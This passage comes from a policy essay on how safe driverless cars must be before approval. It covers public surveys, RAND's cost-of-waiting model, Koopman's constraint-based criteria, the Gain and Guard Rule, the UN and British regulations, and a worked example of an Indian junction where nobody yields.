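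The change is good evidence that explanation matters, but 84 people can't represent the country, and the result depends on the explanation they heard. The researchers recommend making clear that the benchmark matches "only the standard of the very best drivers". The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says only that the standard is higher than the average driver's. A system could be better than the average driver and still fall well short of the best, so the 72.6% may not support the standard as regulators eventually apply it.

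Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, choosing a suitable speed and being considerate. They seldom mentioned casualty rates until the researchers raised them. Judging cars by behaviour suits regulators, who can test it before a car goes into service, long before they could have proof about deaths. It also reveals failures that don't show up in crash rates, such as Waymo's school-bus violations. But regulators still need crash statistics, because careful-looking behaviour in a test can't show how often rare failures will occur.

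Participants also cared about who checks the cars. When asked afterwards which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world crash data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Many distrusted information from manufacturers.

### Recent polls on fear

American polls give a less clear picture of what people require. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, in which 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier, and six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one. Over a longer period, however, drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars but more comfortable with automated trains, according to the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and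 Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026).

Broderick (2026) reports that more Americans are now open to robotaxis, though many still have concerns. Ardary (2026) reports a poll in which Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies.

Most Los Angeles County residents are sceptical about the safety of driverless ride services, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents between February and May 2026, and only 5% had used such a service. Waymo has a good safety record in the county, but many residents may not have known about it.

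How uneasy people are about driverless cars doesn't show how safe they want the cars to be. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the British the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Their greatest fear was job losses, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026), and lower crash rates would not remove that fear. Most Londoners were uncomfortable too, but YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that they tended to expect the cars to become as safe as human-driven ones one day.

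### Countries with looser traffic

Most evidence on acceptable safety comes from countries with fairly orderly traffic, so few surveys can show what people on disorderly roads would accept. The studies above that measured a required level of safety did not cover India. China is the closest case, though an imperfect one.

China had more than twice as many road deaths per person as South Korea in the table, but Chinese respondents accepted only about a fifth as much risk from human drivers as South Korean respondents did. The Chinese answers therefore don't support the idea that people used to dangerous roads will accept less safety. This is only one comparison between two unrepresentative samples, so it can't establish what Indians would say.

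It would also matter whether people wanted a car to be safer than local drivers or safe in absolute terms. On very dangerous roads, a car could be safer than local drivers and still be far from safe. Answers to "how many times safer?" alone could not show whether people there would be satisfied with such a car.

Surveys of likely passengers would also leave out many of the people at risk, since pedestrians and riders of two-wheelers make up most of India's road deaths. In the British workshops, most drivers thought most other drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. People also disagreed about informal rules. Some rural drivers wanted automated cars to understand hand signals and flashed headlights, and to cross road markings when safety required it, while some rural non-drivers wanted the cars to follow the Highway Code without exception. That disagreement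 would matter far more in a city where drivers settle most conflicts informally.

### What weight to give the answers

Surveys help predict what people will use and tolerate, but a regulator also has to decide what is justified. A car twice as safe as the driving it replaces would halve the harm, even if most people said they wanted it to be five times as safe. Public enthusiasm would not justify a car that put pedestrians in more danger.

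The safety benefit of driverless cars still depends on how many people use them. If a typical 11% of drivers switched to a car that was 10% safer, crashes would fall by only about 1%. Shariff and colleagues also warn that crashes during an early rollout could put people off the technology for a long time. A regulator can reasonably count these effects when estimating how many injuries a policy would prevent, but should treat the survey figures as rough, because people may not act as they said they would once a service is available.

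When licensing driverless cars, regulators needn't give much weight to how safe people want a car to be before they'll ride in it, since those people can decline to ride. Pedestrians and other drivers can't avoid sharing the road with driverless cars, so their views on what to allow deserve more weight. Liu, Wang and Vincent call the acceptable level of risk "a political matter" and don't propose their ratio as a rule for immediate use.

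Views that people still hold after learning the facts should also count for more than their first reactions. If people underestimate road casualties, a regulator can correct the mistake. But wanting a safety margin can be sensible when the evidence is uncertain. If a company's true crash rate could be twice its estimate, its cars would have to appear twice as safe as human drivers before anyone could be confident that they were at least as safe. Independent checks could reduce that uncertainty, and therefore the margin that people have reason to demand.

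## Laws and arguments about the right bar

Regulators need better grounds than public opinion for setting a safety standard for driverless cars. The simplest argument for a low bar starts from the harm human drivers already do. More than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2023, so if driverless cars would kill even slightly fewer, each year without them would mean more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, who headed NHTSA in 2016, asking, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?"

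### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared three policies, which would allow driverless cars into general use once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average American driver. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, their model covered 500 scenarios that differed in how the cars were introduced, adopted and improved.

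Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any of the conditions tested. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported that the 10% policy could prevent thousands more deaths than the stricter policies over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

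A rough calculation helps to explain such large numbers:

lives saved per year = deaths with human drivers × share of driving automated × reduction per mile

With 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that did a tenth of all driving and were 10% safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year, while cars that did half of all driving and were 90% safer would save 18,000. Early release therefore saves few lives directly. Most of its benefit depends on cars improving faster once they are on the road, as RAND expects, because reaching the later stage a year sooner would save about as many lives as 45 years at the early stage.

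That expectation is plausible, but a small supervised fleet might give developers much of the same information as a large one. Early crashes could also put people off the technology, as Shariff and colleagues warned, and so delay the stage when it saves the most lives.

The 10% policy is also hard to apply. RAND had earlier calculated that showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take about 11 billion miles of driving. At release, nobody could tell from death counts whether a car was 10% safer or 10% more dangerous than human drivers, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's estimate.

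Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that the same long-run reasoning could justify releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers if this brought much safer ones sooner. Kalra and Groves do not propose that, but a developer in a hurry may take the risk anyway. Today's road users would bear that risk for the benefit of future ones.

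Waymo's cars already have more than 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets they serve, so the choice between Kalra and Groves's 10% and 75% policies no longer matters for injuries there. The argument is now about how fast such a service should expand. About 2.4 million people are injured on American roads each year. If cars with Waymo's 82% reduction did 1% of the driving, about 20,000 fewer people would be hurt each year, assuming the reduction held on other roads.

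This case is much stronger than the popular one, which Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) describes as the belief that full deployment should follow as soon as the cars are "even a hair better" than the average driver. The stronger case rests on a large measured benefit, so it applies only to systems and places where that benefit has been measured. Waymo's record doesn't support deploying a newcomer that has no record of its own, or deploying Waymo's cars on the Bangalore side street.

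### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen treat a reduction in total harm, or "positive risk balance", as only one requirement for driverless cars. The cars must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would count as negligence in a person. They should conform to the industry's safety standards, have no specific defects of the kind that regulators act on, and meet ethical and equity concerns. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, adds defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's, obedience to road rules with justifiable exceptions, and no increase in deaths across the whole transport system.

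The difference from a single safety score is easy to write down. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are a car's results on the various requirements, a single score accepts the car when

*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … ≥ *t*

for some weights *w* and threshold *t*. Koopman would accept it only when

*s*₁ ≥ *t*₁, *s*₂ ≥ *t*₂, …

all hold, so that a very good result on one requirement can't make up for failing another. He takes the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. None of the thresholds has to be perfection, and once a car meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back.

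One reason for having several requirements is that a car can be safer than the average driver for reasons unrelated to its self-driving software. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the national fleet, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Turning on the automation makes these cars more dangerous, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of the braking. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite a similar real case, in which early users of a driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, although their cars were reportedly still much safer than the average American car.

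A rule against specific defects can miss a high overall crash rate. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads could be much more dangerous than they are now, but no single fault would explain the crashes, so there would be nothing to recall. The overall crash rate would reveal that problem, but it would not reveal a specific fault offset by good results elsewhere.

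### When the remaining deaths follow a pattern

In Koopman's best-known example, every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight, and deaths drop from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, each hit by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman expects the public to talk about the children instead of the 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks they would be right to do so.

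He calls such a pattern a risk hot spot, meaning a recurring type of incident or a group of victims in which a system's harm is concentrated. Here, total deaths would fall by three-quarters, but pedestrian deaths would rise above the 2022 figure. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians that year, and far fewer of the victims were schoolchildren.

The example raises several objections at once. The victims are vulnerable people who gain nothing from the cars in that situation, the cars are breaking the law, and a single fault seems to be behind every death. Other examples in Koopman and Widen's paper separate these objections better. One, which they quote from another researcher, isolates the transfer of risk by supposing that automated cars save 1,000 occupants but kill 100 more pedestrians. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining one happens because a car rolled through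 a stop sign. No group is worse off, so the objection must be to the lawbreaking or to the failure to fix an obvious fault.

Defenders of early release reply that every extra requirement can delay cars that would save lives. In Koopman's example, returning to human drivers for a month while engineers fixed the fault would cause a net 2,500 extra deaths. If those were the only options, the cars should stay on the road.

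They rarely are, because a pattern clear enough to identify is often clear enough to avoid. Keeping the cars away from school zones until the fault was fixed would prevent nearly all the deaths without giving up the 30,000 lives saved. After one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo similarly kept its fleet off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Risk hot spots are therefore a strong reason to restrict where a system drives, but a weaker reason to withdraw it everywhere.

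If nobody can find a way to protect the 100 pedestrians, a strict rule against transferring risk would give up 900 lives. Koopman accepts that meeting the other constraints may mean saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" at first. Part of the argument for accepting this is fairness, since passengers choose to ride in the cars but pedestrians don't choose to share the road with them. But people who both walk and ride might be safer overall with the cars than without them. The fairness objection is strongest where few pedestrians are also passengers, which is likely in an Indian city where many people on foot or on scooters could never afford a robotaxi.

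Koopman's requirement that cars stop for school buses is reasonable for any car on the road. His requirement about the whole transport system is more doubtful, because a company could fail it by attracting passengers from trains, even if its cars drove well. A reader commenting on his essay adds that new trips have value too, and that society would not accept a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways just because it reduced crashes.

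### The Gain and Guard Rule

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously hurt in crashes, proposed a much higher bar. Its *Safety First, Always* calls this the Gain and Guard Rule. Under this rule, before full commercial deployment, a system must show at least a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes compared with human driving, averaged over all the operational design domains in which it may drive. It must also not increase any of these rates in any single domain.

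If *w* is a domain's share of the miles, *h* the human rate there and *s* the system's rate, the two parts are

Gain: *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … ≤ (*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …) / 10

Guard: *s*₁ ≤ *h*₁, *s*₂ ≤ *h*₂, …

The system in the earlier example was 42% safer than people overall but three times as dangerous on disorderly roads, and it would fail both parts.

In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner, the organisation's policy counsel, compares the human benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. He wants the tenfold minimum to rise towards a hundredfold over time. His model is commercial aviation, whose passengers are up to 1,000 times less likely to die per mile than people in cars.

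Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the framework and endorses it, argues that ten times safer isn't too much to ask because Waymo already achieves it. That is true only of serious crashes, of which Waymo has about a nineteenth as many as its benchmark predicts. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, which makes it 5.6 times safer. The benchmark predicts about 1,020 injury crashes, so a tenfold standard would allow 102, and Waymo had 182. Of those, 88 were front-to-rear crashes, and in most such crashes someone else runs into the Waymo. By the insurance institute's count of police-reportable crashes, Waymo was about three times safer than human drivers.

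Applied literally, the rule would stop the safest known operator from deploying at full scale, so the argument about the harm of waiting applies strongly to it. The framework addresses this with five stages, from simulation to full deployment, and regulators decide when a company may advance. Changing Lanes gives "twice as safe" and "four times as safe" as example thresholds for supervised pilots. The stages reduce the harm of waiting but don't remove it, because a service held at the pilot stage replaces less human driving.

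The main criticism in Changing Lanes concerns the Guard part. Deaths are so rare that dividing a system's record into many domains leaves too little data to show whether it is more dangerous than human drivers in any one of them. A single unlucky crash might disqualify a good system, or a regulator might dismiss a real danger as bad luck.

The formulas make this problem hard to avoid. The Guard part adds protection only in domains that would produce less than a tenth of all the harm if people drove the same miles, and those domains usually have few miles and few crashes. In any other domain, a system that did worse than people would fail the Gain part anyway, because the harm there would use up its whole allowance.

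Changing Lanes proposes judging each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and unlawful behaviour instead of deaths, with domains and minimum sample sizes agreed in advance. This would help considerably, because a small domain has too few deaths to judge by. Over 1% of Waymo's 271 million miles, human drivers at its average benchmark rates would have about 10 injury crashes but only 0.06 fatal ones. Four or fewer injury crashes would therefore be good evidence that the cars were safer than people in that domain, while having no deaths would be almost no evidence.

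The framework also has a separate system for lawbreaking, called the Lawful AV. Persistent violations, such as blocking crossings, would lead to a review, then suspension, then loss of the licence to operate, even if nobody was hurt. This would let regulators act on violations, which they can count long before they can estimate a death rate.

### The United Nations regulations

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving at Levels 3 to 5. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the two differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind countries such as Japan and the members of the European Union, where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which decide how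 much of it to put into national law.

UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the binding regulation will take longer. Under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months to block it. The UN received the text on 28 July, so that period runs into 2027.

Both texts require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they set few fixed tests. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It must also run an audited safety management system for as long as the vehicles are in use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines by Waymo staff, proposes a similar basis for releasing a system.

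After release, manufacturers must promptly report critical events, such as collisions and driving outside the operational design domain, and submit safety data every year. This monitoring is sensible because deaths are too rare for any safety case to include proof about them before a large fleet has driven.

The rules are based on the assumption that software won't learn in the vehicle in a way that changes its driving in real time. A method like Fang and colleagues', which adjusts the system after each camera frame, would be hard to fit into this framework. A developer could still adapt a system to new traffic by collecting local data, retraining the system outside the vehicle and releasing an update.

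The main weakness is that nobody has precisely defined the competent and careful driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, supported the global regulation but objected that the draft did not define this baseline or explain how to show that a system matched it. It also objected to a requirement that a system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because stopping distances and other people's behaviour make some collisions unavoidable.

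Officials are writing guidance that could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises one proposal, under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept and take national differences into account. They could compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both. Manufacturers could therefore set a standard that suits Bangalore, but two of them could also set very different standards for the same street.

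The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has asked for a firmer requirement in its comments on draft rules. It wants systems to be safer than the level recent accident data show for the same service or area, so that a weak system can't look acceptable by comparison with old national averages.

### Britain's three options

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses much the same driver, although it reverses the words to "careful and competent". Two law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, had considered three possible standards:

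1. the safety of a competent and careful driver
2. the safety of a driver who is never to blame for a crash
3. a better overall record than the average driver's

Everyone who replied to the Commissions' consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In 2022 the Commissions left the choice to ministers. The government at the time proposed the first option, which 56% of respondents to a later consultation supported and 39% opposed.

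The third option is the claim that started this debate. The second sounds stricter, but like Mobileye's safety rules, it excuses crashes that are someone else's fault. Koopman would ask whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash. If another driver ran a red light and the car had time to stop but didn't, that driver's fault wouldn't excuse the car.

The Act requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and British roads should be safer than they would have been without the vehicles. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 and consulted on them until 9 September.

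In its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, the government set the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. It argued that this standard already improves on the average driver and matches the UN rules. It added that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that extra requirements would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. The argument about delay is a modest version of RAND's, applied to a much higher starting point than 10%.

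The complaint about definitions also applies to the government's chosen standard, careful and competent driving. The government's call for evidence produced no clear definition of it, only lists of behaviour such as anticipating hazards and controlling the car smoothly. Officials in Britain and the Netherlands are trying to make the standard testable by borrowing from human driving tests. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a reference driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

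The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions. Early fleets would be too small to prove they had met it, local crash records are unreliable in places, and the results would arrive after the decision to authorise. The government therefore plans to test behaviour, on the assumption that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will have a similar safety record. Rare failures could make that assumption wrong, so the annual review of fleet performance that the Act requires is an essential check.

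Several principles address the same concerns as Koopman's constraints. Vehicles should obey traffic law, drive predictably, interact safely with vulnerable road users and respond to the emergency services. They should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is weaker than the Guard part of the American proposal, because "disproportionate" could permit a small increase in risk for one group in exchange for a large benefit to others.

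### A junction where nobody yields

Suppose two busy streets in an Indian city cross at a junction with no signs, signals or lane markings. The law gives priority to traffic from one side, but drivers ignore this and stop only when something is already in their way.

Under the average-driver standard, a driverless car may cross in any way that injures fewer people than local drivers do. It could edge forward as they do and rely on faster reactions. It could also stay where it is, since a car that never moves injures hardly anyone. Applying the standard also requires a local human injury rate, which probably doesn't exist for such junctions.

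"Careful" is the easiest of the legal terms to apply. The car should approach slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, and should never depend on others giving way. Koopman would also have it slow down because the place is chaotic, before any particular person becomes a threat.

"Competent" pulls the other way, because a competent driver gets across. If vehicles on the other street arrive at random and never slow down, the average wait for a long enough gap is

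wait = (e^(*qg*) − *qg* − 1) / *q*

where *q* is the number of vehicles per second and *g* is the gap in seconds that the car needs.

| Traffic on the other street | Average wait for a 6-second gap | Average wait for a 3-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle every 4 seconds | 8 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| One vehicle every 2 seconds | 32 seconds | 4 seconds |
| One vehicle every second | 6.6 minutes | 16 seconds |

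The cautious car loses a few seconds in light traffic, but in the heaviest traffic it blocks the street for more than six minutes, and drivers behind it may take risks to get around it. The draft UN rules also prohibited unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that waiting at a turn without a protecting signal is normal. Although this would cover a wait of half a minute, it is doubtful whether it would cover one of six minutes.

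Requiring an autonomous car to drive legally helps less than one might expect. If the car has priority but other drivers ignore it, the car can lawfully wait, and must do so to be careful. If the car doesn't have priority, the law requires it to wait for traffic that may not stop coming. It can then be careful and legal but not competent, unless it sometimes moves into a gap when another driver has priority.

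### Breaking a rule that everyone breaks

The first British principle requires vehicles to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and the fifth requires them to behave in a way that other road users understand. The two conflict at this junction. The draft UN text required compliance with traffic rules "in accordance with the application of relevant law", which may allow for how authorities apply a rule in practice. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that traffic laws often need judgement and can't simply be copied into a technical standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a stricter Chinese approach, a test method with 398 criteria that holds automated vehicles to the same rules as human drivers.

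Koopman would allow justifiable departures from traffic rules in extenuating circumstances, comparable to what a reasonable human driver would do. Crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a local habit does, and the answer should depend on what the rule is for.

Some traffic rules mainly coordinate people. A rule about who goes first works because everyone expects it to be followed. Where nobody expects that, an autonomous car that follows the rule can cause the collision it is meant to prevent, so there is good reason for the car to follow local custom instead, at low speed and ready to stop. Other rules protect people regardless of what anyone expects. Stopping at a red light at a pedestrian crossing still protects a child when most drivers ignore the light, and one more car running it adds to the danger, so the fact that other drivers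 run it doesn't justify an autonomous car doing the same.

Many rules do both jobs, so somebody has to decide which departures from them are acceptable, and that decision shouldn't be left to the software alone. One driver who edges through a junction out of turn has little effect, but a company that programs thousands of cars to do so has adopted a policy. A regulator could require the company to list such departures in its safety case, limit the speed at which they may happen and report how often they occur.

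The regulator should also look at who gives way. A scooter rider has more to fear from a collision with a car than the car's passengers do, so the rider is more likely to stop. A car that relies on riders stopping could have a good safety record for its own passengers while shifting risk onto riders. Koopman and Widen's rule against risk transfer would address this problem, but an average of all injuries might not reveal it.

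Under the tenth British principle, comparisons with people should use comparable locations and drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and follow traffic rules. This benchmark is hard to define at a junction where nobody follows the priority rule, because there are no such drivers to record. An assessor would have to use rule-following drivers from elsewhere, who might do badly there, or ask skilled local drivers to define good behaviour. Asking local drivers seems better, provided the assessor also checks injuries and doesn't mistake every local habit for skill.

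### Approval for named places

A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by approving a system only for particular places and conditions. The UN safety case has to cover the whole operational design domain, and the British principles require vehicles to stay within their limits and to suit the territory where they operate. Under an equivalent rule in Bangalore, a company could cite a good record in Phoenix to support its application but would still need evidence from local streets. Such a rule would also account for places where Waymo doesn't drive, which have a weight of zero in its benchmark.

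A regulator could gather local evidence without waiting years for crash data. It could ask for drone counts of who yields at representative junctions, simulations based on those counts, and supervised drives with every intervention logged. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed addition to the UN guidance that would name animals among the things a system may encounter in test scenarios, which is relevant in a city with cows in the road.

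International recognition of approvals could weaken this protection. Under the agreement behind UN Regulation No. 185, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in another without further approval. An authority used to orderly traffic might approve a system that later operates where people yield less. Naming the territories in the operational design domain would reduce this risk, as long as the authority asks for evidence from each one.

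Limiting autonomous vehicles to named places can also exclude difficult streets, leaving the people there with human driving that may be the most dangerous in the city. If a regulator never authorises trials on those streets, nobody will collect the evidence needed to open them to autonomous vehicles.

A map also doesn't fully describe the conditions that matter. Most domains specify roads, speeds, hours and weather, but traffic at a junction can change its behaviour while all of these stay the same. A regulator could add a condition about behaviour, such as a minimum share of other drivers who give way. The car would then have to count yields as it drove. By the earlier calculation, it could notice a fall from 98% to 60% after about ten encounters, but by then it would already be in the looser traffic and would need a safe way out. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco,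 many junctions changed suddenly while Waymo's cars were still inside their approved area.
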